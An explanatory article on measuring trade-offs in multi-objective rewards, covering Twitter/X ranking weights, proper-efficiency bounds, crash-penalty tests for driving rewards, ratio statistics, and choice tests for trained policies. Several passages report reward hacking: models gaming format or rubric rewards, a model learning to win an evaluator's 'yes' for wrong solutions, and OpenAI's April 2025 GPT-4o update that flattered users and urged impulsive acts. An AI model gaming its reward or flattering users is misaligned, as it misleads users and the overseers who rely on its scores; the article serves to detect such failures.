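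The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* that the code Twitter released in March 2023 did not contain the formula. Twitter stores the weights elsewhere because it adjusts them often, so it had to publish them separately. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) found 30 weight parameters in the older code, all with a default value of zero, so anyone filling in the table from the code alone would have entered zero for every weight.

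The table below uses the published 2023 weights and invented predictions for a single post, which come from *Engagement Weight Calculator*, a web page about the formula. Both rates show how far the chance of a like could fall, in exchange for an improvement in that row, without lowering the formula's score. For negative feedback, an improvement means a lower chance of it.

| Reaction | Weight | Like chance given up per percentage point gained | Predicted chance | Contribution to the score | Percent of like chance given up per 1 percent gained |
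|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 1 | 20% | 0.10 | 1 |
| Retweet | 1 | 2 | 10% | 0.10 | 1 |
| Meaningful click | 11 | 22 | 15% | 1.65 | 16.5 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 27 | 5% | 0.675 | 6.75 |
| Reply that the author engages with | 75 | 150 | 1% | 0.75 | 7.5 |
| Negative feedback | −74 | 148 | 2% | −1.48 | 14.8 |

Suppose the policy may give up at most 5 percent of likes for a 1 percent gain in any other metric. Four of the rows exceed this limit. For example, raising the chance of a meaningful click from 15 to 15.15 percent, a relative gain of 1 percent, adds 0.0165 to the score. Lowering the chance of a like from 20 to 18 percent, a relative loss of 10 percent, subtracts 0.01. A post with both changes would therefore move up the feed.

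The last column depends on the predictions, which are invented. Twitter's explanation, quoted in the calculator, is that it set the weights so that the different reactions would contribute nearly equal amounts on average. If they did, every rate in the last column would be close to 1 for an average post, even though the raw rates run from 1 to 150. The contributions in the table differ by a factor of more than 16, so either this post is unusual or the weights no longer balance, and only real averages could show which.

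The table also lacks a row for quote posts. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) reports no published weight for them and uses its own value of 2.0 in a simulation. An engineer who finds such a gap in a training reward should check whether another component already covers the metric.

Twitter's weights don't reliably show what it valued. *Choosing the Right Weights* (2023) argues that a good weight depends on how noisy a prediction is and how easily people can game the behaviour, as well as the behaviour's value. On data covering about 70 million web addresses shared on Facebook, weights that allowed for noise delivered more value to users than weights that didn't. A platform might therefore give likes a low weight because they are a poor guide to what people value, even if it wants people to enjoy the posts. The implied exchange rates still show which trades raise the score,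 but not whether the designer intended those trades.

The weights have changed considerably since. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, by CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, reported that a reply was worth 27 retweets in the first published version, against 13.5 in the table. According to *X just open sourced its algorithm*, X (formerly Twitter) left the weights out when it released rewritten code in May 2026. Kumari's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reports that the August release includes them again, but leaves out the systems that use the Grok language model to predict whether a post breaks the rules.

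The Space Lab's *X Phoenix Algorithm 2026 Just Revealed What Gets Reach* (2026) gives the new weights as 20 for copying a post's link, 5 for a reply, 4 for following the author, 1 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. A one-point increase in the percentage chance of a reply is now worth as much as a 10-point increase in the chance of a like, down from 27 points. With the same invented predictions, the percentage rate for replies falls from 6.75 to 2.5, which is within the limit of 5.

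However, a single table of weights no longer covers every post. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post about the August code, describes a bonus that raises the reply weight from 5 to 20 for some original posts when the author and the viewer follow each other. With the bonus, a reply counts as much as 40 likes.

The same blog post gives a weight of −234 for reports. The weights multiply predicted chances, not counts, so the blog post rejects the popular conclusion that one report cancels out 468 likes. Reports are also much rarer than likes. Suppose that across typical posts the chance of a report runs from zero to 1 in 10,000, and the chance of a like from zero to 40 percent. Reports can then change the score by about 0.023 and likes by 0.2, so likes have more influence on the order of the feed. But a post with a 1 percent chance of a report would lose 2.34 points, while even a certain like adds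 only 0.5. An engineer should therefore check rare extremes as well as the typical range.

### The worst trade that the weights allow

The theory of proper efficiency turns the table into a guarantee about the best-scoring policy. Take a policy P on the Pareto front and any alternative Q that beats it on some metric i. By Geoffrion's definition, P is properly efficient if there is a single finite number M such that, for every such Q and i, P is ahead of Q on at least one other metric j and

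(P's shortfall on i) / (P's lead on j) ≤ M.

For someone switching from Q to P, P's shortfall is a loss and its lead is a gain. M therefore caps the observed ratio of loss to gain for at least one of the metrics that P improves.

A policy can be on the front without meeting this condition. *Proper Efficiency and Cone Efficiency* (Weidner, 2017) discusses an example that can be adapted to metrics where more is better. For every positive number a, there is a policy that reaches a on metric 1 and 1/a on metric 2. All of these policies are on the front. The policy at (1, 1) trails the one at (1000, 0.001) by 999 on metric 1 and leads it by only 0.999 on metric 2. Because a has no upper limit, no finite M works for any of the policies. A weighted sum with positive weights has no best policy here, because the score grows without limit as a increases.

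Kesarwani, Shukla and colleagues (2019), in *Approximations for Pareto and Proper Pareto solutions and their KKT conditions*, point out that Geoffrion's bound M is unknown beforehand and can differ from one solution to the next. They study a version in which the decision maker fixes the bound in advance. Herrmann-Wicklmayr and Flaßkamp do the same under the name "L-practical proper efficiency", which requires M to be at most a chosen L.

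Their L is a single trade-off limit for all pairs of objectives, so it makes sense only if the objectives are on comparable scales. In one test, they stretched three objectives to scales of 1, 3 and 9, and their method no longer excluded only the parts of the front with extreme trades. Dividing each objective by its range corrected this.

With two metrics, the bound follows directly from the weights. Suppose P has the highest weighted sum, and Q beats it by d on metric 1 but trails it by g on metric 2. Since Q can't have the higher score,

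w1·d ≤ w2·g, and therefore d/g ≤ w2/w1.

If the implied exchange rate is within the limit, the best-scoring policy makes no steep trade relative to any available policy. This holds for any shape of front, including one with dents or jumps.

Sources disagree about the bound when there are more than two objectives. Herrmann-Wicklmayr and Flaßkamp use the same ratio of weights for any number of objectives. Rinne, Nikulin and Mäkelä (2026), in *KKT conditions for optimization with generalized invex fuzzy functions*, restate Geoffrion's theorem with an extra factor of the number of objectives minus one.

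The factor is needed because gains on two metrics can together outweigh a larger loss on a third. Suppose Q reaches 100 on each of three metrics and P reaches 90, 106 and 106. With equal weights, P scores 302 and Q scores 300. P has lost 10 units on metric 1 and gained 6 on each of the others, so its exchange rate against either one is about 1.67, which exceeds the weight ratio of 1.

The general proof works the same way. If P has the highest score among m metrics and trails Q by d on metric i, then its weighted gains must add up to at least w_i·d. P can be ahead on at most m − 1 metrics. At least one of them, metric j, must therefore supply an equal share or more, so P's gain g_j on that metric satisfies

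w_j·g_j ≥ w_i·d/(m − 1), and therefore d/g_j ≤ (m − 1)·w_j/w_i.

With three metrics and equal weights, the bound is 2. P would approach it if its two gains were only slightly more than 5 units each. The version without the factor is correct when only two metrics change.

Whether the factor matters depends on how people judge a loss. Suppose they would give up one unit of metric 1 for one unit of either of the others, and would add the gains together. P's gains of 12 units then justify its loss of 10. When people add gains this way, keeping each pair of weights within its own limit is enough, however many metrics there are, because the best policy's loss can't exceed what people would accept for all its gains combined.

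The check is much harder to pass if a single gain must justify the whole loss. The largest ratio between two weights is at least 1, so the guaranteed bound for m metrics is at least m − 1. If the limit is 5 for every pair, no choice of weights can guarantee it for more than six metrics. The document-transcription reward mentioned earlier has thirty-four terms, so its bound is at least 33. Such a reward may still produce a good policy, but its weights alone can't rule out a large loss on one metric for a small gain on another.

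These guarantees apply to the policy with the highest score, which training may not find. They also require the score to be a weighted sum of the metrics themselves. Bonuses for reaching a threshold and caps on penalties break that condition, so the engineer should also score some complete outcomes.

### Two tests on driving rewards

To apply the test from Knox and colleagues, an engineer picks two outcomes that nearly everyone would rank the same way, adds up the reward for each, and checks that the better one scores higher. The test needs no trained policy, unlike the choice tests in a later section.

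A review of reward functions for driving compared the scores of a car that crashes halfway to its destination and a car that stays parked. Nine of the ten papers it examined in detail gave enough information for the calculation, and in seven of those the crash scored higher. If a car earned 10 points per kilometre and lost 20 for a crash, for example, crashing after 5 kilometres would earn a net 30 points, while staying parked would earn none.

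A wrong order reveals a fault but doesn't measure its size. For that, Knox and colleagues add a third outcome, a successful trip, and find the chance of success at which driving and staying parked score the same on average. If p is that chance, then

reward for parking = p × (reward for success) + (1 − p) × (reward for a crash).

Suppose a successful trip earns 100 points, a crash loses 50 and parking earns nothing. If p is the probability that a trip succeeds rather than ending in a crash, driving and parking have the same expected reward when 100p − 50(1 − p) = 0, which gives p = 1/3. Driving therefore has a higher expected reward than parking even if almost two trips in three end in a crash.

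Knox and colleagues convert p into a distance, which is easier to compare with human driving:

kilometres per crash = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × length of a successful trip.

The fraction p/(1 − p) is the number of successful trips per crash, and the 0.5 is added because each crash happens halfway through a trip. On a 10-kilometre trip, the example gives (0.5 + 0.5) × 10, or one crash every 10 kilometres. This matches a direct count, since one successful trip and two crashes cover 10 + 5 + 5 = 20 kilometres. This reward function would have passed the first test, because a crash scores −50 and parking scores 0.

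The formula can also be used to find the crash penalty from an acceptable crash rate. If people will accept at most one crash per million kilometres, there must be 99,999.5 successful 10-kilometre trips per crash. With 100 points for each success, the crash penalty has to be 9,999,950 points. A designer who picks a penalty because it looks severe next to the other numbers will probably set it far too low.

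This calculation underlies the earlier comparison with drunk teenage drivers. All nine reward functions failed that comparison, including the two that passed the first test. Even the strictest would give a higher reward for driving than for parking to a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as those drivers.

The human figure is approximate. Knox and colleagues started from police-reported crashes among drivers aged 16 and 17 and multiplied the risk by 37 to account for alcohol. But even a tenfold error would make little difference to the conclusion. One of the nine is a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. The survey covers research published by 2021, so it doesn't show how companies set crash penalties for cars on the road today.

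The same method works wherever a policy has a safe default and a risky alternative. Suppose a language model earns 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for admitting that it doesn't know and −0.25 for a wrong answer. If p is the probability that its answer is correct, answering and admitting ignorance earn the same expected reward when p = 0.25(1 − p), or p = 20 percent. Above that threshold, guessing earns more on average. People who want an answer only when the model is at least 90 percent sure would need a penalty of 9 points.

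Knox and colleagues calculated their totals without discounting later rewards, although nearly all the papers used discounting in training. With a discount factor of 0.99 and ten steps a second, a crash one minute ahead counts for only about 0.25 percent of its full penalty. An engineer should therefore repeat the test with the discount factor that training will use, especially if the car has to act early to avoid the crash.

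### When a heavy penalty prevents learning

The main objection to these tests is that a heavy crash penalty can teach a new policy to stay parked. If the policy crashes on half its trips and loses 10 million points per crash, it loses about 5 million points per trip on average by driving and none by staying parked.

Knox and colleagues suggest raising the penalty gradually, and also suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well. They argue that the true reward function is part of the task's definition, so it shouldn't depend on how well the current policy drives.

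One way to schedule the increases is to use the numbers in the example. If a success earns 100 points and the policy has a chance q of crashing on each trip, driving beats parking only if the penalty is below 100(1 − q)/q. The penalty therefore has to stay below 100 points when the policy crashes on one trip in two, below 900 when it crashes on one in ten, and below 9,900 when it crashes on one in a hundred. The full penalty of about 10 million is usable only when the policy crashes on fewer than about one trip in 100,000.

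A designer may be tempted to stop adjusting the penalty early, because the car is already driving and a higher penalty might make it park again. All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward by hand until the learned policy was satisfactory. A designer who works this way can easily keep a penalty because it helped training, without checking how much crash risk the reward allows. With a penalty of 900 points, driving still scores the same as parking when the car crashes once every 95 kilometres.

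It would help to keep the temporary rewards separate from the true ones and report a policy's score on both. Knox and colleagues closely examined eight papers that added rewards to guide learning and found that none had clearly separated the two. The engineer should run the preference and indifference tests on the true reward function, then on the one in use at the end of training. If the results differ, the schedule has left some of the temporary reward in place.

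## Measuring the trade a trained policy has made

To find out which trades a trained policy has made, an engineer has to run it and a baseline policy on the same tasks and compare the results on each metric. Checking the reward formula shows only which trades would raise the score.

### The baseline and the evaluation

The engineer should choose the baseline before seeing any results, because the choice can change the conclusion. Suppose metric 2 is 100 for the system now in use, 92 for the model that training started from, and 90 for the trained policy. The loss is 10 units against the system in use but only 2 against the starting model. The engineer should use the first comparison to decide whether to replace the system in use, and the second to learn what training did.

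Both policies have to go through the same evaluation. Verma describes a trained language model that beat its base model by 16.7 points when both always chose the most likely next word, but trailed it by 23.6 points when both could reason at length before answering. A limit on answer length can also produce a false loss. If training on metric 1 makes answers longer and the limit cuts them off before the conclusion, metric 2 falls even though the model could have answered correctly. The engineer should record how often answers hit the limit. The engineer should also record the software versions, because a library change left Verma unable to reproduce one result.

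### A separate record for every component

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues write the recommendation to report components separately as a formula. If the reward is a weighted sum of K components, the evaluation should produce a list of K returns,

J = (total of r1 over the run, total of r2 over the run, …, total of rK over the run),

instead of one number. Safety limits need the same treatment. Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019), in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, propose a separate count of violations for each limit, both during training and after the system goes into use.

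It helps to log each component's weighted contribution as well, because the contributions add up to the change in the score. In the earlier example, with a weight of 0.92 on metric 1, policy B leads policy A by 0.12 points. Metric 1 contributes +0.92 to that lead and metric 2 contributes −0.80. Someone who saw only the 0.12-point rise would not know that metric 2 had fallen by a tenth.

Raw values should be recorded before any scaling or capping. If the reward counts metric 2 only up to 90, the capped component is logged as 90 for both policies, even though A reaches 100.

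Verma's log has one line per run of the agent. Each line contains the total reward, each component, whether the answer was right, the searches, any formatting errors and the version of the reward code. He recommends keeping the full text of the answers too, so that engineers can compute new metrics for old runs. If that takes too much space, he keeps everything from evaluation runs and only a sample from training.

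### Metrics outside the reward

A log of reward components can't show a loss on something the reward leaves out. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model answered questions about charts and was rewarded only for the format of its answers. The reward grew 4.7-fold while accuracy grew 1.1-fold. Accuracy rose by 0.172 per unit of reward, compared with 0.724 to 0.769 for rewards that took the answer into account. The model had not traded accuracy away, since accuracy still rose slightly, but the reward curve was a very poor guide to it.

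To choose the extra metrics, an engineer can ask how a policy could most easily score well on each component of the reward. If a component rewards short answers, for example, the easiest way is to omit information, so the evaluation should measure completeness. The evaluation should also cover what the current system already does well, because people tend to stop mentioning those things when they write down what they want.

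The evaluation tasks should not appear in training. Ideally, the extra metrics also should not share a judge or data source with the reward. If the same model scores politeness in training and in evaluation, a policy that has learned to exploit that model's mistakes will score well in both.

### Checkpoints and seeds

Evaluating only the last checkpoint (a copy of the policy saved during training) can miss when a loss began, and evaluating only an early one can miss the loss altogether. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model earned reward when an evaluator answered favourably to questions such as whether its solution was correct. Accuracy improved strongly at first, then levelled off. When the researchers continued training far past that point, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to get a "yes" for wrong solutions.

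The training step at which a policy starts to make this trade is hard to predict. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes eight settings in which researchers deliberately biased the reward, for example toward certain words or toward answers that praise themselves. Where the model exploited the bias, the biased reward kept rising while an unbiased one fell or levelled off, but the step at which this began varied substantially. In two settings the model never exploited the bias, though the paper suggests that it might have with many more training steps. A good result at one checkpoint is therefore weak evidence that a longer run will avoid the problem.

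Someone who evaluates twenty checkpoints and picks the one with the largest loss will tend to overestimate that loss, because bad luck probably contributed to the measured result. Evaluating the checkpoint again on fresh tasks removes this bias.

The engineer should also repeat the whole training run with different random seeds and look at each result before averaging them. If five runs end at policy A and five at policy B, metric 2 averages 95, a level that none of the ten policies has.

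Verma gives the standard formula for the number of seeds. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference Δ between two policies at the usual 5 percent significance level, each policy needs about

n = 2σ²(1.96 + 0.84)²/Δ²

training runs, where σ is the standard deviation between runs that differ only in their seed. The variation between checkpoints of one run is a different quantity and can't replace it. With Verma's σ of about 5 percentage points, a difference of 5 points takes 16 runs per policy, 3 points takes 44 and 2 points takes nearly 100.

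The formula implies that when a policy trades a large loss for a small gain, an engineer will usually be sure of the loss long before knowing whether there was any gain. If both metrics vary by 5 points between runs, detecting a loss of 10 points takes about 4 runs per policy, but detecting a gain of 1 point takes about 390.

### Losses that an average hides

Suppose ten equally large groups of users each start with 100 units of metric 2, and the average falls to 90. Every group may have lost 10 units, or one group may have lost all 100 while the others lost nothing. If every group gained 1 unit of metric 1, the average exchange rate is 10 units of metric 2 lost per unit of metric 1 gained in both cases. In the second case, however, the rate for the group that lost everything is 100. A policy checked only on its average rate would meet a trade-off limit of 12 in either case.

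Dulac-Arnold and colleagues suggest analysing each group of users, tasks or objects separately. They also suggest measuring conditional value at risk, the average result over a chosen share of the worst runs. For example, one robot might cause 1 unit of damage on every trip, while another causes none on 99 trips and 100 units on the hundredth. Both average 1 unit per trip, but over the worst 1 percent of trips the averages are 1 and 100.

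To measure rare disasters, the engineer has to count them and run enough trials to see some. If a policy causes a serious accident once in 1,000 runs on average, an evaluation with 1,000 runs has a 37 percent chance of containing none. With 3,000 runs, the chance is still 5 percent.

### Why the exchange rate is hard to estimate

The gain in a steep trade is often small, and dividing the loss by a small, uncertain gain makes the exchange rate very uncertain. Franz (2007) explains in *Ratios* that if the errors in the denominator follow a normal distribution, the ratio has no mean or variance, because the denominator can come arbitrarily close to zero.

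Suppose an engineer estimates a gain of 1.0 with a standard error of 0.4, and a loss of 10 with a standard error of 1, where the standard error is the typical size of the error in an estimate. The two errors are independent. The estimated exchange rate is 10 raw units of loss per raw unit of gain, but errors in both estimates make it uncertain.

Franz recommends a method that the statistician Fieller published in 1940. It takes each possible exchange rate θ in turn and checks whether the data are compatible with a loss of exactly θ times the gain. If they are, loss − θ × gain should be close to zero, relative to its own standard error. The 95 percent interval therefore contains every θ for which

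(loss − θ·gain)² ≤ 1.96² × (SE of loss² + θ² × SE of gain²).

With the numbers above, this becomes

(10 − θ)² ≤ 3.84 × (1 + 0.16θ²), or 0.385θ² − 20θ + 96.2 ≤ 0,

which holds for θ between about 5.4 and 46.5. The interval extends much further above 10 than below it because the rate shoots up as the gain approaches zero.

If the standard error of the gain is instead 0.6, the coefficient of θ² is negative, about −0.383, and the inequality holds for every θ above about 4.4 or below about −57. The interval has no upper end. Negative values of θ mean that the policy got worse on both metrics. The data are compatible with losing 5 units per unit gained, with losing 5,000, and with losing about 10 units for no gain.

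Fieller's method gives an interval for the exchange rate with two endpoints only if the gain differs significantly from zero, which here means exceeding 1.96 standard errors. A gain of 1.0 is 2.5 standard errors when the standard error is 0.4, but only 1.67 when it is 0.6. In the second case, if the loss were only 1, with a standard error of 1, the method would not exclude any exchange rate.

Other methods always return an interval with two finite ends. The delta method, a common approximation, gives 1.9 to 18.1 for the original example. An engineer using it would treat a rate of 3 as plausible and rule out a rate of 30, whereas Fieller's method rules out 3 and keeps 30 as plausible. Franz cites a theorem that any method unable to produce an unbounded interval can fall arbitrarily far short of its stated confidence. The same problem affects the usual bootstrap, which recalculates the ratio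 on resampled data, and the practice of reporting exchange rates only when the interval is finite.

Computing a rate for each seed and averaging the rates is also a mistake. Suppose two runs each lose 10 units, and one gains 0.1 while the other gains 1.9. Their rates are 100 and about 5.3, which average to about 53, but the average loss divided by the average gain is 10.

### Testing the trade against the limit

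Fortunately, an engineer rarely needs the rate itself. The decision depends only on whether the loss is greater than L times the gain. So the engineer can calculate

D = loss − L × gain

and test whether it is above zero. No division is involved, so a gain near zero causes no trouble. If the errors are independent, the standard error of D is the square root of (SE of loss² + L² × SE of gain²).

With L = 3, D is 10 − 3 = 7 and its standard error is √(1 + 9 × 0.16), or about 1.56. The 95 percent interval runs from 3.9 to 10.1, so the trade is steep. If the standard error of the gain is 0.6, the standard error of D rises to about 2.06 and the interval widens to 3.0 to 11.0. The trade is still clearly steep, even though the interval for the exchange rate has no upper limit.

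The result depends on L, as it should. The table uses the original standard error of 0.4.

| Limit L | D | Standard error of D | 95 percent interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 1.56 | 3.9 to 10.1 | Steep |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 0.6 to 9.4 | Steep |
| 6 | 4 | 2.60 | −1.1 to 9.1 | Undecided |

The verdict changes between 5 and 6 because Fieller's interval starts at 5.4, and the two methods use the same inequality.

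"Undecided" should not count as a pass, because a team could then clear any policy by testing it badly. To show that a trade is acceptable, the engineer needs the whole interval for D to lie below zero, which seldom happens with a small evaluation.

The signs of the two changes also need checking. If metric 1 fell and metric 2 rose, the policy has traded in the opposite direction, and the limit that applies is the one for giving up metric 1 to gain metric 2.

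Health economists have long had the same problem. They compare treatments by the extra cost per unit of extra health. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Regression methods for cost-effectiveness analysis with different censoring times or terminating events*, point out that this ratio can be infinite when the health effect is near zero. Many health economists therefore use the net benefit, which is the health gained times the most that people would pay per unit of health, minus the cost. This is D with its sign reversed. According to *Handling Uncertainty in Cost-Effectiveness Analysis*, this approach came about because confidence intervals for the ratio were difficult to find.

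When people haven't agreed on a limit, the engineer can plot D and its interval over a range of limits, as *Real-World Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* does. In the example, the line for D reaches zero at L = 10, and the edges of its interval reach zero at 5.4 and 46.5. With the larger standard error, the upper edge never reaches zero, which is why the interval for the exchange rate has no upper end. The plot shows that the trade is steep whether someone's limit is 2 or 4.

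The assumption of independent errors often fails. Runs that move further from A towards B gain more and also lose more, so the errors in the gain and the loss are correlated. The simplest solution is to calculate one number for each run,

S = metric 2 + L × metric 1,

and subtract the new policy's average S from the baseline's. The difference is D, and the spread of S between runs already reflects the correlation. With L = 3, policy A scores 400 and B scores 393, so D is 7. S is itself a composite score, with its weights set exactly at the limit, so a steep trade always lowers it.

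The same number can help find groups for whom the trade is worse. *A Tutorial on Net Benefit Regression for Real-World Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* (Chen, Bang and Hoch, 2024) calculates the net benefit for each patient, then fits a regression on the treatment, the patient's characteristics and combinations of the two. A large coefficient on a combination points to a group for whom the treatment adds more or less net benefit than average. For a trained policy, an engineer would calculate S for each task, then fit a regression on the policy, the type of user and combinations of the two.

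Chen and colleagues describe this search as a way to generate hypotheses. With twenty groups and a 5 percent significance level, about one will look different by chance, so a suspicious group needs a new evaluation. The regression also has to account for tasks from the same training run sharing a seed. Testing one run on ten thousand tasks measures that run precisely but gives very little information about what the next run would do.

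### A search agent that gave fewer right answers

Verma's search agent, the earlier example of a warning sign, is a useful case for this routine. The agent was a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, and its reward was the sum of five components. The correctness component measured how much the words of the agent's answer overlapped with those of the correct answer. The other four, one for grounding and three search penalties, counted whether or not the answer was right, so a wrong answer copied from a retrieved page could earn full grounding points.

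Between steps 500 and 1,000, exact matches fell from about 26.8 to 19.9 percent while grounding rose to about 88 percent. Around step 1,302 the run collapsed, and answers ran into the length limit. Verma doubled the limit and the collapse came back, so he concluded that the structure of the reward was to blame. (He later made the other components count only to the extent that the answer was correct, a repair that a later section examines.)

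Verma recorded an accuracy metric separately from the training score, and without it the run would have looked successful to him. But the published figures do not show how much accuracy the agent lost per point of grounding gained, because he describes grounding at step 500 only as improving. The loss would be about 0.25 points if grounding was 60 percent at that step, and 2.3 points if it was 85 percent.

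The size of the fall is also uncertain. Verma gives no number of questions, number of seeds or margin of error for the 26.8 and 19.9 percent. Elsewhere in the book he says he originally chose checkpoints using about 36 questions per dataset, where the margin of error on a single score is about 16 points either way. On 500 questions per dataset, some of his best results shrank by 7 to 11 points. If the two averages came from six datasets with 36 questions each, the fall of 6.9 points would have a margin of about 8 points and could be chance. With 500 questions each, the margin would be about 2 points and the fall would be clear. But two evaluations of the same later version of the agent, both with 500 questions per dataset, gave 30.8 and 23.1 percent. Verma has not resolved this difference, which is larger than the fall.

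Exact match is a strict measure. In a sample log entry, the agent answers a question about the capital of Burkina Faso with a sentence that begins with the right city, but the answer is not counted as an exact match. If rewarding grounding led the agent to write fuller answers, some of the lost matches may have been correct answers in the wrong form. Reading a few dozen of them would show whether this happened.

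It is also unclear which component lowered accuracy. Verma writes that the agent learned to search a lot, but his figures for step 1,000 show about one search per question. Some questions need several searches, and he had earlier gained about 15 points by allowing the agent up to four turns, so the search penalty and the grounding reward may both have reduced accuracy. Verma set out to train agents with one component removed, but the run without grounding ran out of memory around step 618, he paused the one without the search penalty around step 250, and the one without the repetition penalty had not started. He also lists a run with the plain sum that completed without collapsing, though its results declined, which is hard to reconcile with the sum itself causing the collapse.

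The case is a good reason to suspect a bad trade and would have justified stopping the run. It is weak evidence about how large the loss was relative to the gain, or what caused the trade.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An evaluation can miss a decline that none of its metrics measure, as happened when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The company finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025, and began to withdraw it three days later because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

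OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, including ones for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The GPT‑4o update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. A shorter post, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

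A small weight on user feedback might be enough to favor flattery. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a flattering answer scores 0.1 lower than an honest one on the primary signal and 0.5 higher on user feedback. The flattering answer earns more if feedback has more than one fifth of the primary signal's weight.

Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, including most of those that tested behaviour. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, giving the new model to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The people who tried it seemed to like it. But the reactions OpenAI measures in such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had just become part of the reward. A policy trained to earn more thumbs-ups should do well on that measure whether its answers have become better or only more flattering, so this part of the test was not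 independent of the training.

Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process and had not told the testers to look for it. It had to weigh a few people's impressions against favourable numbers, and it released the model. OpenAI has since called that decision wrong and said it will add sycophancy evaluations and let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the A/B tests look good.

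OpenAI describes the process frankly, but its account includes no weights and no measurements of the gain or the loss, so readers can't tell whether the exchange rate was 2 or 200. OpenAI also calls its explanation an early assessment. The update changed the model's memory and the freshness of its data along with the feedback signal, and separating these causes would take the kind of tests that a later section describes.

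Each change had looked beneficial on its own, as one would expect near the point where the best policy switches. In the earlier example, B becomes the best policy when the weight on metric 1 passes 0.909. If one change raises the weight from 0.900 to 0.906 and another adds a further 0.006, neither change alone alters the best policy, but together they do. OpenAI did test the combined model, which is the obvious safeguard, but none of the tests measured sycophancy, so they could not show the loss.

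## Testing one policy with graded choices

Comparing a trained policy with its baseline gives the exchange rate of only one trade, the one that resulted from training. The same policy might accept a much worse trade if offered one. To find out, an engineer can give the policy a series of choices in which the gain on metric 1 stays at 1 percent while the loss on metric 2 rises in steps, and count how often the policy takes the trade at each step. This test requires no retraining and, unlike the indifference tests on a reward function, no knowledge of the reward.

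### Fitting a curve to the choices

Suppose the engineer runs 100 trials at each of five losses and gets the counts below. The last column comes from a fitted curve.

| Loss on metric 2 | Trades taken in 100 trials | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 95 | 93 |
| 5% | 80 | 84 |
| 10% | 55 | 53 |
| 15% | 20 | 20 |
| 20% | 5 | 5 |

The curve is logistic, the usual choice for yes-or-no data:

chance of taking the trade = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b × loss))).

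Standard software finds the a and b that make the observed counts most likely, here a = 3.16 and b = −0.304. The chance is one half where a + b × loss = 0, so the switch point is −a/b, a loss of 10.4 percent. Because the gain is 1 percent, this is also an exchange rate of 10.4 percent of metric 2 per percent of metric 1. With 500 trials, the 95 percent interval for the switch point runs from about 9.6 to 11.2 percent.

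The steepness is b. Each extra percentage point of loss multiplies the odds of taking the trade by exp(−0.304), or 0.74. The chance of taking it falls from 90 to 10 percent as the loss grows from 3.2 to 17.7 percent, a range of 2 × ln 9 / 0.304, or about 14.5 points.

With a trade-off limit L of 5, this policy fails because it takes 55 of 100 trades at twice the limit. With L at 12, the switch point is within the limit, but the policy still takes one trade in five at a loss of 15 percent. The team has to decide how often it will tolerate a steep trade. If it will tolerate one 5 percent of the time, this policy passes only once L reaches about 20. A policy with the same switch point and a slope ten times as steep would pass easily at 12.

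A gradual curve can also come from pooling different situations, since the policy may switch sharply at 5 percent in some and at 15 percent in others. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) similarly proposes that a language model's repeated choices combine several different rankings. The engineer can check for this by repeating each situation many times and fitting a switch point to each. If the switch points differ a lot, the average hides the situations in which the policy accepts the worst trades.

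Two extra choices help show whether the policy responds to the trade at all. It should nearly always accept a 1 percent gain with no loss and nearly always refuse a loss with no gain.

### Choices for a control policy

For example, a delivery robot in a simulator might be scored on speed (metric 1) and the battery charge left at the end of the trip (metric 2). The engineer adds a fork to the map. One branch matches the baseline, and the other shortens a ten-minute trip by 6 seconds but drains more charge because it crosses rougher ground.

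To measure the actual losses, the engineer saves the simulator's state at the fork, forces the robot down each branch in turn and lets the policy finish the trip. These may differ from the planned losses because the policy also adjusts its driving later in the trip. The engineer then changes the ground until the losses are close to 2, 5, 10, 15 and 20 percent, restores the saved state and lets the policy choose.

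The robot must be able to sense the difference between the branches. If its sensors can't detect rough ground, it will choose the same branch at every step, and the flat curve won't show that the policy tolerates the loss. The forks should also resemble places from training, because the policy's choice somewhere completely unfamiliar may be arbitrary.

Many control policies always take the same action in the same state, so 100 runs from one saved state amount to a single trial. The engineer should vary the starting position, the load and the weather, and mirror half the maps in case the policy tends to turn left.

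### Choices for a language model

For a language model that schedules warehouse work, the engineer can write the options as plans. Plan A ships 1,000 parcels and leaves 50 hours for maintenance. Plan B ships 1,010 parcels and leaves 49, 47.5, 45, 42.5 or 40 hours, depending on the version of the choice. Raw figures are better than percentages because a model may just compare "1 percent" with "10 percent" and pick the plan with the smaller percentage loss.

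The test is better still if the model has to carry out the plan it picks. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task and then do the one they chose. Some tasks were tedious, such as sorting words, and others were creative, such as writing metaphors. The longer version always had twice as many items as the shorter one, which had between 5 and 80 items for most tasks. Each model faced 900 such choices, and Wang and colleagues fitted a logistic curve for each kind of task. Models usually picked the shorter version more often for tedious tasks than for creative ones.

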